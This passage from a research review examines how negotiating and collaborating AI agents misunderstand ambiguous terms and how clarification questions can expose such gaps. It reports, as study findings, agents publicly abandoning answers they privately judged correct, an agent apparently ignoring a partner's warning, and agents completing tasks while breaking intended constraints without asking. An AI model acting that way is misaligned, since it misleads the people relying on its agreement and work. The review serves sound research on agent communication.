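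The agents could have found the problem here, since a square can't be both open and a wall. But the first agent apologised and accepted that (1,2) was a wall "even though it appears as a path on mine". It treated the contradiction as a mistake about the maze and never questioned the notation. The two agents agreed to move down, into a square that was a wall on the second agent's own map.

Similarly, if the sensor seller mentioned a pickup on 15 March, a buyer expecting arrival by the 11th might assume the date was a typo. Noticing something odd helps only if the agent considers that the two sides might be using a word differently.

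Agents that write software together also misunderstand each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. The two agents had to add different but compatible features to the same program, which often meant changing the same code. They could message each other at any time. GPT-5 succeeded on 48% of tasks when one agent built both features and on 28% when two agents shared the work. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 47% and 26%.

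Khatua and colleagues list the agents' false expectations about each other's plans separately from their broken commitments, so the distinction from the resource game also appears in cooperative work. They also found that many messages were vague, inaccurate or too late to be useful. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), letting the agents talk made almost no difference to their success, whereas messages in the resource game roughly tripled the joint score in competitive conditions. Dividing ten units of stone takes a couple of numbers, but two programmers each need to understand where and how the other will change the code.

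In one exchange that Stanford HAI reproduces, an agent warned its partner that copying a heading and a piece of the agent's code would create a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both. Stanford HAI describes this as ignoring the warning, but the partner may have thought that copying the whole section would avoid the conflict. The messages alone don't show which explanation is right, and an agent trying to diagnose the problem during a negotiation would also have trouble telling.

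### How often apparent agreement covers a conflict

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified 3,211 failed discussions between AI agents. Groups of usually three to seven agents had answered questions or written code, read each other's answers and revised their own. Three of the resulting categories are close to hidden disagreement:

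- "Unresolved conflict masked by agreement" means that the group appeared to converge although a real disagreement or competing interpretation remained. It occurred in 153 discussions, or 4.8%.
- "Interpretation mismatch between agents" means that agents understood the task or its terms differently. It occurred in 98, or 3.1%.
- "False equivalence" means that the group treated answers as the same when they referred to different things, dates or values. It occurred in 55, or 1.7%.

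In the sensor order, an agent would make a false equivalence if it treated "at your door by the 15th" and "with the carrier by the 15th" as the same promise. The original problem is slightly different because both sides use the same words.

These low percentages are weak evidence of how often agents misread each other when negotiating contracts. Many of the tasks had a short answer, such as a number or a letter, so two agents that both chose "B" had agreed. Agents can much more easily agree on the wording of a delivery clause while differing on what it requires. Language models also assigned the labels by reading what the agents wrote, and a disagreement that nobody noticed may have left nothing in the text to label.

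Pitre and colleagues also found that agents became more confident as a discussion went on, whether or not they were right. Average confidence rose by 5.5 points out of 100 when the group ended with a correct answer and by 10.5 when it ended with a wrong one, reaching 93 and 89 respectively by the final round. A negotiator that asked its counterparty "How sure are you that we agree?" would learn very little from an answer of 90%, much as speakers learned little from confident listeners in Keysar and Henly's experiment.

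### Concealed views are a different problem

Agents can also appear to agree because some don't say what they think. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a case, such as a question about workplace safety, and asked each privately whether to proceed, block or send it for review. The agents then read scripted comments that hinted at a group preference without stating one, and decided again in public.

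The agents were poor at guessing each other's views. Gemini 3.5 Flash was wrong about what most of the others had privately decided 77.1% of the time. All nine models were also less accurate in public than in private. Gemini fell from 77.6% correct to 61.2%, and Qwen 2.5 7B from 77.0% to 29.2%. When the researchers showed the agents each other's private decisions, Gemini corrected 94.6% of the cases in which it had abandoned a right answer.

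Revealing the private decisions worked because every agent understood "block" the same way and just did not know who supported it. The sensor agents accept the same term but understand it differently. If an observer privately asked each of them whether it accepted delivery within 10 days, both would sincerely answer "yes", and their disagreement would stay hidden. To find it, the observer would have to ask what each expected to happen by 11 March.

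An AI negotiator can hide a disagreement and misunderstand a term in the same negotiation. A buyer's agent might accept a price it dislikes because the seller implies that every other customer pays the same, and also misunderstand the delivery date. Asking the agent for its honest opinion of the deal could reveal its doubts about the price, but not the misunderstanding, because the agent doesn't know it has the date wrong.

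### Why a good score can hide a misreading

The table above also shows that negotiators can reach a good result while misreading each other. Gemini found misaligned mental models in 17.1% of rounds that achieved the best possible joint result. If we apply the table's rates to the number of rounds of each kind, about 42% of misaligned rounds ended in the best possible result and about 70% avoided a void round. Checking only whether the orders fitted the supply would therefore have counted most of the misunderstandings as successes.

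Two agents might completely misunderstand each other's projects and still happen to order different resources. That would be luck, like the sensors arriving on 9 March.

Researchers usually score negotiations by their results. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* compares its test framework with six earlier ones, five of which evaluate only outcomes, such as the number of deals or how much value the parties obtained. These are reasonable measures of bargaining skill. *PieArena* (2026), for instance, drew on more than 25,000 negotiation transcripts from AI agents and 167 sessions between people at a business school, and reports that the best agents negotiate at the level of MBA students. But outcome measures can miss misunderstandings about what was agreed. For example, an agent can secure an excellent price while expecting delivery by a date that its counterparty doesn't intend to meet.

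Suppose a simulated sensor deal is worth $56,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $45,000. At a price of $50,000, a typical scoring rule gives the buyer $6,000 and the seller $5,000, even if they disagree about what "delivered" means. If the sensors are worth only $47,000 to the buyer when they arrive on 16 March, the buyer loses $3,000 and the joint gain is $2,000 instead of $11,000, but the score stays the same.

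Most negotiation games give every term a fixed meaning. An offer of ten stone means the same thing to both agents, and the software works out the consequences. This makes results easy to compare, but it rules out the central problem of a badly worded contract, which is that the parties can read the same term differently. To measure how often that happens, researchers would need to use terms that allow more than one reading and record each agent's reading before the outcome is known.

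Tests that use ordinary language can still miss the difference. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) trains agents using a model that decides whether they have reached an agreement. The model's instructions require both agents to consent explicitly to the same plan, but let it find agreement while they are still discussing minor details, as long as the main direction is settled. This may be sensible for training, but in the sensor order the main direction was settled from the beginning and the expensive mistake was in a detail.

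In the maze experiment, Davidson and colleagues deliberately scored each route under whichever coordinate system gave the best result. This avoids penalising agents for unusual notation, but it also means a correct route doesn't prove that both agents used the same coordinate system.

### Whether newer models do better

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The main models in the resource game were small or mid-sized, and *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* lists larger flagship models and pairs of people as untested. The paper does include extra games with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which reached the best joint result in 79.2% of fully compatible rounds when playing itself, compared with 43.8% for Qwen 3.5 Flash. It does not report how often Qwen 3.6 Plus misread its partner.

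*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, found a similar improvement across more than 30 models and 5,000 negotiation games. More capable agents created more joint value, although they also took more from weaker counterparties. Some of that improvement probably came from better understanding. But pairs in the resource game often reached the best result while misunderstanding each other, so the rise in joint value can't be used to measure how much understanding improved.

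The maze experiment gives a more direct reason to expect progress. When OpenAI's o3 model spoke first, it explained that row 0 and column 0 were at the top left and that it would write the row before the column. GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, explained its symbols but didn't propose a coordinate system. On a scale where 1 means the agents reached the goal, pairs of o3 agents averaged 0.88 and pairs of GPT-4.1 mini agents averaged 0.39. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of two GPT-4.1 mini agents that continued without it. This kind of grounding would have prevented the Grok agents' mistake.

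Stronger models had more disputes over notation and strategy than medium-strength models. That may be a good sign, because agents must notice a difference before they can argue about it. Pairs of the same model had fewer disputes than mixed pairs, which could mean that they understood each other better or that they shared blind spots.

But a company can't choose its counterparty's model, and a strong agent may not make up for a weak one. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation, but only 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 copied its partner's informal style and agreed to the first move without setting out the whole map, which it had done when it spoke first.

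## Can a language model recognise that a term has two readings?

Language models can often find an ambiguous term when told to look for one, but they raise many false alarms and rarely mention ambiguity unprompted. Almost all the evidence comes from single models judging questions, rules and contracts, with a few comparisons against people. None of it comes from agents during a negotiation.

An agent can check a clause for ambiguity in three ways before raising it with its counterparty. It can ask a model whether the clause has more than one reading. It can have the model write several interpretations or paraphrases and measure how much they vary. Or it can give the clause to several interpreters, such as different models, and count how many choose each reading.

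### Asking the model directly

Liu and colleagues released AmbiEnt, an early benchmark for recognising ambiguity, in 2023. It is based on the standard task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer can depend on how an ambiguous sentence is read. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on AmbiEnt and reported accuracies from 30% to 70%.

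Karamolegkou and colleagues also made a harder test by changing single words in ambiguous sentences. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person could have the telescope. If "book" replaces "telescope", only one reading makes sense, because people don't use books to see. On sentences of this type, three of the four models were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The fourth, Gemma, did slightly better, but only because it labelled almost every sentence ambiguous.

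The models' internal activity was more informative than their answers. A simple classifier trained on that activity could tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones with over 90% accuracy. But this test used only 142 variations of the telescope sentence, so the classifier may have learned which objects people can see with.

Models differ widely in how much ambiguity they recognise. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge the questions, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones but also called many clear ones ambiguous. GPT-4 was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

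When Su and Cardie put the same questions to the models without mentioning ambiguity, the models nearly always answered without asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model settles on one meaning of an open-ended term without the deliberation people would normally give it. A buyer's agent might therefore be able to explain both readings of "delivered within 10 days" if instructed to look for them, but otherwise negotiate as if there were only one.

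When Su and Cardie gave the models relevant background passages, the models became more likely to call a question clear, whether or not it was, and got no better at spotting ambiguous ones. A long contract might similarly make a delivery clause look settled without specifying which days count.

Language models also raise many false alarms on contracts. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of more than 7,500 real contracts into which a language model inserted flaws such as vague wording, missing terms and contradictions. In one of the two source collections, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 92% of the contracts with inserted ambiguities. But fewer than half of the contracts it flagged had been altered. Based on the published figures, it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts, so an agent would learn almost nothing from a flag. Some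 of those flags may have been correct, though, because the unaltered contracts were real documents and probably had some ambiguities of their own.

The newest models with published results did much better on an easier task. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business problem and asked GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 to identify them. About 96% of the types that Gemini named were correct. All four models were nearly perfect at spotting imprecise definitions, the category that "delivered" would probably fall into. But the researchers gave the models a list of ambiguity types and told them to find exactly three. A negotiator doesn't know whether a contract contains three ambiguities or none, and the test doesn't measure how often these models would raise false alarms in that situation.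 There seems to be no comparable test of the leading models of late 2026.

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) compared direct ratings with judgments about concrete cases and found that decisive-sounding language can also distort the ratings.

### Using a checklist to predict disputes

A model may do better if it answers specific questions about a text instead of giving a general verdict. Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal tested this on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and written rules determine which bets pay out. For *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* (Free Systems, 2026), they collected 10,000 of these rules from the platforms Kalshi and Polymarket. GPT-4.1 scored each rule from 0 (clear) to 3 (severely ambiguous) on ten possible flaws, such as the lack of a named source to settle the question. Hall and Paschal then trained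 a much simpler model to predict from those ten scores which Polymarket contracts people had disputed.

The predictions had an AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) of about 0.75. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen disputed contract has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen undisputed one, so the predictions ranked about three in four such pairs correctly. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

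When disputes are rare, most of a system's warnings can be false even with an AUC of 0.75, because AUC does not measure the share of warnings that are correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 contracts will end in a dispute. A system with an AUC of about 0.75 might flag 14 of those, along with 30% of the other 980, which is 294 contracts. Only 14 of its 308 warnings, or about 5%, would precede a dispute. Such warnings could still be useful if checking a flagged clause takes one message, but they would be a poor reason to abandon a deal.

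The strongest warning signs were a vaguely defined central question, uncertainty over which entity counted, and a missing settlement source. An agent could check the sensor contract for similar gaps by asking which event counts as delivery, which calendar applies, and whose record proves the date.

Hall and Paschal point out that the wording may not have caused the disputes, because events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for. GPT-4.1 might also have known about some of the disputes from its training, and Hall and Paschal plan to test the method on contracts that haven't been settled. Disputes are also an imperfect stand-in for hidden disagreement, because someone who stands to lose money may contest a clear rule, and nobody will contest an ambiguous one if every reading gives the same outcome.

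### Sampling interpretations

Another approach is to test whether a model's answers change when the question is reworded slightly. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made small mechanical edits to questions, such as swapping a word for a synonym or replacing "who" with "which person", and measured how much the answers disagreed. Across four sets of questions about texts and images, asking the models directly gave average AUCs of 0.49 to 0.58, while the better of the two editing methods for each model reached 0.63 to 0.64. The improvement was consistent, but the models were small and a score of 0.64 still puts more than a third of pairs in the wrong order.

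Having a model paraphrase the question can remove the ambiguity, because the model has to interpret a sentence before it can paraphrase it. If it rewrites "delivered within 10 days" as "at the buyer's door within 10 days", it removes the ambiguity of "delivered" before anyone has measured it. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in one of their image tests. When they replaced the mechanical edits with a model's paraphrases, the AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.64, and the answers to ambiguous questions varied even less than when the wording was left unchanged.

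Comparing answers can also miss an ambiguity because different interpretations can lead to the same answer, a problem that *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically. For example, "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether height means the highest occupied floor or the tip of the spire. Similarly, sensors that arrive on 9 March are on time under every reading of the delivery clause. Conversely, two wordings of one interpretation can get different answers because the model is unsure of the facts.

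Nahum and colleagues therefore have a model list ways to clarify the question instead of answering it. They group the clarifications that mean the same thing and measure how evenly the list divides among the groups. For the sensor clause, "reaches the factory" and "arrives at the buyer's door" would go into one group and "handed to the carrier" into another. This raised the average AUC only slightly, from 0.609 to 0.633, but required 4 to 26 times less generated text than the methods that compare answers.

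The method can also weight each reading by the plausibility the model assigns it. This matters for contracts because a model asked for alternative readings can nearly always produce one, and a far-fetched reading should count less than a common one.

### Measuring how far a panel divides

Suppose ten interpreters read the sensor contract. Eight take "delivered" to mean arrival, and two take it to mean handover to a carrier. Entropy is a standard measure of how divided they are. If pᵢ is the share of interpreters who choose reading i, then the entropy in bits is

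H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

For this panel,

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits.

Entropy is 0 for a unanimous panel and 1 bit for a panel split evenly between two readings. It rises quickly when only a few interpreters dissent, so even a 9–1 split gives 0.47 bits.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025; a version appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026) applied entropy to rules for AI behaviour. Five open models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

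These rules are much vaguer than most commercial terms, so a panel should disagree less often about a delivery clause. Still, the experiment shows that models given the same words and facts can reach different verdicts, and a hidden disagreement between two agents would begin the same way.

He et al. reduced the disagreement in two ways. Telling all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading a rule narrowly, usually helped, though the effect depended on the rule. Rewording the rules was more effective. In a separate test, one model judged compliance under twelve methods of interpretation, and a second model reworded the five rules that divided those judgments most. For a rule about torture, the average entropy of the judgments fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

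But the original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new one only said that it must not "promote or condone" it. A response that takes no position would satisfy the new rule but arguably break the original. Most of the seven people who compared the selected revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, so a shift like this is easy to miss. The sensor agents could run into the same problem. Any panel would probably reach a unanimous verdict on "handed to a carrier within ten business days", but that wording is the seller's version of the deal. A buyer's agent that rewrites a clause only to make it clearer could give up the arrival date the buyer's factory needs.

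### What the rest of the contract can settle

A term that is ambiguous on its own may be clear in context. If the sensor contract also puts the risk on the seller until the goods reach the factory, "delivered" more likely means arrival.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the contract. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models were right 88% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the specific language of the contract.

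An agent could use a model to work out which reading of "delivered" best fits the other terms, but the usual reading may not be what these parties want. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Although the models still did better than the people, a buyer with an unusual requirement is the one most likely to be harmed by a standard interpretation.

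A hidden term is also different from a hidden disagreement. Arbel and Hoffman could check each prediction because the parties had agreed on an answer and written it down. If the sensor buyer and seller never had a shared understanding of "delivered", a model can still predict what a typical contract would say, but there is no shared meaning for it to recover.

### From an ambiguous text to a disagreement

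Suppose each sensor agent reads "delivered" as a randomly chosen member of the ten-person panel would. The chance that one agent means arrival and the other means handover is

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The agents would therefore share a reading about two times out of three, even though "delivered" is clearly ambiguous. If "days" also divides interpreters 8–2, independently of "delivered", the chance that the agents agree on both words is 0.68 × 0.68, or about 46%. A contract with several mildly ambiguous terms therefore probably contains at least one hidden disagreement.

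Real buyers and sellers are not random members of a panel. Two companies that have traded for years may both count business days without having written this down, in which case the ambiguity is harmless. But buyers might generally take "delivery" to mean arrival, while sellers take it to mean handover. A panel with equal numbers of each would divide evenly, and the same calculation would predict disagreement in half of all deals, even though every buyer would disagree with every seller.

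Parties can also disagree about words that seem clear. In 1863 a Liverpool merchant sold 125 bales of cotton to "arrive ex Peerless from Bombay". As Hall and Paschal recount, two ships called Peerless were sailing that route, one leaving in October and the other in December, and each side meant a different one. A model that saw only the contract would have no reason to flag the name. To find the problem, it would need the shipping schedules or an answer from the other side about which ship it meant.

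Sometimes a term seems clear until something unusual happens. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, traders on prediction markets had bet about $57 million on whether Cardi B would "perform", according to Mondaq's *It's Not on the House*. Most people would have said they knew what "perform" meant until she appeared briefly in the background of another artist's show without a microphone.

An ambiguity check is therefore more useful for choosing which terms to discuss than for deciding whether two agents agree. It uses only the text, so it gives the same result for old trading partners as for strangers.

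### Why a panel of similar models can miss the difference

A panel measures disagreement well only if its members vary as much as the actual parties do. Suppose ten closely related models always read "delivered" the same way, but one in five unrelated models would read it the other way. The entropy of the ten models' readings is 0 bits, and adding ten more from the same family wouldn't reveal the disagreement.

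Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to benchmark questions they both got wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so more than 99% of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so a panel of the best available models could be less varied than a panel of mediocre ones.

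In an older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in an exam of more than 12,000. On the most extreme of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did.

These questions had correct answers, whereas an ambiguous contract term may have none, so the percentages don't apply to such terms. But there is some evidence that models also share habits of interpretation. All five models in He and colleagues' panel leaned towards broad readings of rules, even though they came from three developers. A panel like that would tend to underestimate the risk of disagreement with a counterparty that reads its contracts narrowly. Arbel and Hoffman found that differently trained models kept predicting the same hidden term. The models were usually right when they agreed, but their agreement would be misleading for an unusual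 deal.

A company can make its panel more varied by using models from different developers and assigning them different approaches, as He and colleagues did with their twelve methods of interpretation. For the sensor contract, one model could read the clause as a factory manager waiting for parts, and another as a shipping clerk whose job ends when the lorry leaves. If they disagree, the buyer's agent has found a term worth raising with the seller, but even if they agree, the seller's agent may still have a reading that no model on the panel produced.

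## Which question should a negotiator ask, and is it worth asking?

A clarification question asks the counterparty how it reads a term. It is worth asking if the expected loss it prevents outweighs the burden of asking. The best question is one the counterparty would answer differently if it read the term differently. Language models vary widely in how often they ask, and many of their questions are vague or cover several things at once. This evidence comes from single models working for a user, usually a simulated one, and from logs of people talking to chatbots, not from agents negotiating with each other.

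### What a question is worth

The general idea is known as the value of information. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, trace it to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. For a clarification question, a simple version is

value = p × d × L − c,

where p is the chance that the parties have different readings, d is the share of such mismatches that the question exposes, L is the loss if the mismatch comes to light too late, and c is the cost of asking.

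Suppose the buyer's agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the seller reads the delivery clause differently, and that finding this out after signing would cost the buyer $5,000. Asking a question costs $50, mostly through delay. The question exposes 90% of mismatches and never raises a false alarm, and the agents can repair any mismatch it exposes at no further cost. Without the question, the expected loss is 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,000. Asking prevents 90% of that loss, or $900, for an expected net gain of $850.

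If the seller's answer reveals no difference, a small risk remains. There was a 2% chance of a mismatch that the question would miss (0.2 × 0.1) and an 80% chance of no mismatch at all. The chance of a mismatch after a reassuring answer is therefore

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80) = 0.02 / 0.82 ≈ 2.4%.

The remaining expected loss is about $122, so a second $50 question could still be worth asking. But it would have to detect disagreement that the first one missed, and rephrasing the first question probably wouldn't do that.

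The agent doesn't need an accurate estimate of p, because with these numbers the question is worth asking whenever the chance of a mismatch is above 1.1%. Even a warning from an ambiguity checker whose warnings are right only 5% of the time, like the hypothetical one for prediction markets, would be enough reason to ask.

Repairs usually cost something. If the seller needs $1,200 for a faster carrier and the buyer pays it, each exposed mismatch saves $3,800 instead of $5,000, and the value of the question falls to $634, which is still far more than the cost of a message.

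*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule for agents that work for a user: ask when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of asking. It divides the cost into interruption, delay and lost trust but doesn't quantify them.

### Why "Do we agree on delivery?" is a poor question

Information gain measures how much an answer reduces uncertainty. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write the expected gain as

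I(G; A | Q, x) = E_A[H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)].

Here G is what the other side has in mind, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. H is entropy, used above to measure how divided a panel is, and E_A is the average over possible answers.

With a 20% chance of a mismatch, the buyer's agent starts with 0.72 bits of uncertainty, the same as for the panel that split 8–2. Asking "Do we agree on delivery?" removes none of that uncertainty, because a "yes", like "agreed", is consistent with either reading.

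"If the goods reach us on 16 March, are they late?" is a much better question because it leaves out the word "delivered" and asks about a consequence instead. A seller that takes "delivered" to mean arrival will say yes. A seller that takes it to mean handover will say no, or that it depends on when the goods shipped, and either reply exposes the difference.

The question can still miss a mismatch. A seller that means arrival but counts business days has a deadline of 15 March, so it will agree that 16 March is late. The buyer, however, expects the goods by the 11th. If one in ten possible mismatches is of this kind, the question exposes the other 90%, as in the calculation above, and the expected gain is about 0.59 bits.

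Asking about Friday 12 March would also expose this mismatch. The buyer has the strictest reading, so its best question is about a date just after its own deadline. The buyer would call that date "late", and a seller with any other reading would have reason to disagree. Agents can also test many such cases systematically, but changing one date is enough here.

Information gain doesn't account for the stakes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agents disagree about label colour, and that this disagreement would cost the buyer $20. A question certain to reveal whether they disagree would gain one bit, more than any question about the delivery mismatch, but it would cost $50 to ask and save an expected $10.

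A question can also hide a mismatch by taking the answer for granted. If the buyer asks, "Since the sensors will be at our door on the 11th, what time should we expect the driver?", the seller's agent might reply "around noon". Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested three models with questions that presupposed false claims about German political parties. In one example, a Llama model described voters' anger that the AfD opposed permanent border controls, although the party supports them. A negotiator's leading question could similarly get an answer that looks like agreement.

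### Whether models ask when they should

In 2024 Omar Shaikh and colleagues compared dialogue written by language models with human conversations. According to Lachenmaier and colleagues, the models were 77.5% less likely than humans to use grounding acts, such as clarifications and follow-up questions, and often presumed common ground instead.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real chats. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and the chatbots did so in 2%. This gap doesn't by itself show that the chatbots clarify too little, because users and assistants have different jobs. In another set of conversations, people playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

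The same paper introduced Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from real chats. Some call for a clarification question, some for a follow-up question and some for neither. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but asked the right kind of question only 2.22% of the time when one was needed.

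The score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose to 54% when it was also instructed to ask a question whenever a forecasting model predicted trouble. The researchers had used similar forecasting models to choose the test requests, so the method had an advantage it would lack elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that part of the problem is a habit of answering immediately, which instructions can change.

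Newer models ask far more often when they have a tool for asking questions. Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could at least partly complete, removed information to create 285 incomplete versions, and let the agents question a simulated user. On the 100 versions that tested software tool use, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs, and its success rate rose from 42% without the simulated user to 74% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs and gained the same 32 points, from 39% to 71%, with fewer questions per run. On coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

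To see how the burden of asking affected behaviour, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. When the user was described as a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions across 300 runs, and the answers raised its score for partial progress by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When the user was described as a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. This last increase of 80 questions added only 2.3 points, compared with 6.6 points for the previous increase of 62.

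A language model reviewed GPT-5.2's questions and found problems with their quality in 97% of the runs where the agent asked any, most often because it had combined several questions into one. The reviewing model also found that GPT-5.2 had misinterpreted the user's reply in 30% of these runs. Even a good answer from the seller is of little use if the buyer's agent reads its own assumption into it.

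Vague wording can be more dangerous than a missing detail. Pu and colleagues noticed that agents often made a confident wrong guess when a phrase like "the file" replaced a detail, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to spot. The sensor contract has this problem because it uses "delivered" where it should give the detail.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared ambiguous and missing information in *AM-BENCH*. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote a complete version and six others, each with the goal, the context or a constraint either ambiguous or missing. A constraint is a rule about what the agent may do, such as which data it may open. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, for 20,160 runs in total.

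| What was unclear | Runs in which the agent asked | Success without a reply | Estimated success with a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked less than half as often about an ambiguous goal as about a missing one. This is a problem for negotiators because a hidden disagreement normally starts from words that are present and seem to make sense. Agents were even less likely to ask about constraints. When a constraint was ambiguous, they finished 72.3% of tasks but obeyed the intended rules in only 46.6%, so they often completed the work without learning they had done it wrong.

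The success rates in the last column are estimates, because nobody replied to the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This assumes the user would have supplied everything that was missing, so the estimates may be too high for agents that asked for only part of it.

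The harness made a large difference. Across the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in the OpenClaw harness. A company therefore can't tell from the model alone whether its negotiator will ask.

### Teaching models to ask better questions

An agent can be unsure because its next step is difficult or because the request is unclear, and a clarification question helps only with an unclear request. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models report the two kinds of doubt separately and required them to ask a question when they rated their uncertainty about the request at 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. In the sensor negotiation, this method could separate doubt about whether the seller will accept $50,000 from doubt about what "delivered" requires.

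Matsnev tested five models on household and shopping tasks, half of which lacked a detail. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of needed questions that an agent asked with the share of its questions that were needed. On the household tasks the method averaged 0.68, 73% and 36% better than two methods that used a single confidence score. But an agent that always asked would score about 0.67, so accuracy is more informative here. The models were right about whether to ask in 68% of household tasks, compared with 50% for always asking. On the shopping tasks they were right only 49% of the time, and GPT-5.1 asked about barely one in ten incomplete requests.

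The extra reporting may also have distracted the models from the task. Average success across all tests was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with Matsnev's. In some failed runs, the agent reasoned at length about whether the goal was clear and then gave little thought to what to do.

Deng and colleagues avoided this by giving the job of asking to a separate small model. They trained it with a reward based on information gain:

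R = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation).

P is the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal, and the log-probabilities are averaged over the words or word fragments in the goal. A question earns a positive reward if its answer raises P. Staying silent earns zero, so the model gains nothing by asking an uninformative question.

With the trained model's help, the average success rate of five agents on simulated customer-service tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with only 0.3 extra steps per task. In tests with one of the agents, training reduced questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task and improved the results. Rewarding questions that another model rated highly led to worse results than asking nothing, so a question that looks good may not be informative. The tests used only 165 tasks, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

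During training, the simulated user had to reveal details only in response to specific questions. Otherwise the model could have earned its reward by asking generic ones. For example, if a seller answered "Do we agree on delivery?" with its whole shipping schedule, the question would seem very effective, but an agent that learned to rely on it would do badly with a less forthcoming seller.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model with a similar reward for useful answers and a separate reward for asking at the right time. Their system, CIGAsk, loses points if it ignores an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one. On questions about financial tables, it asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. The same base model, when only prompted to choose between asking and answering, asked more often on clear queries (41.0%)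 than on ambiguous ones (32.9%).

Only about 16% of the queries were ambiguous, so roughly three in five of CIGAsk's questions were still unnecessary. That rate would be acceptable if a question cost $50 and might prevent a $5,000 loss, but less so if each question interrupted a busy person.

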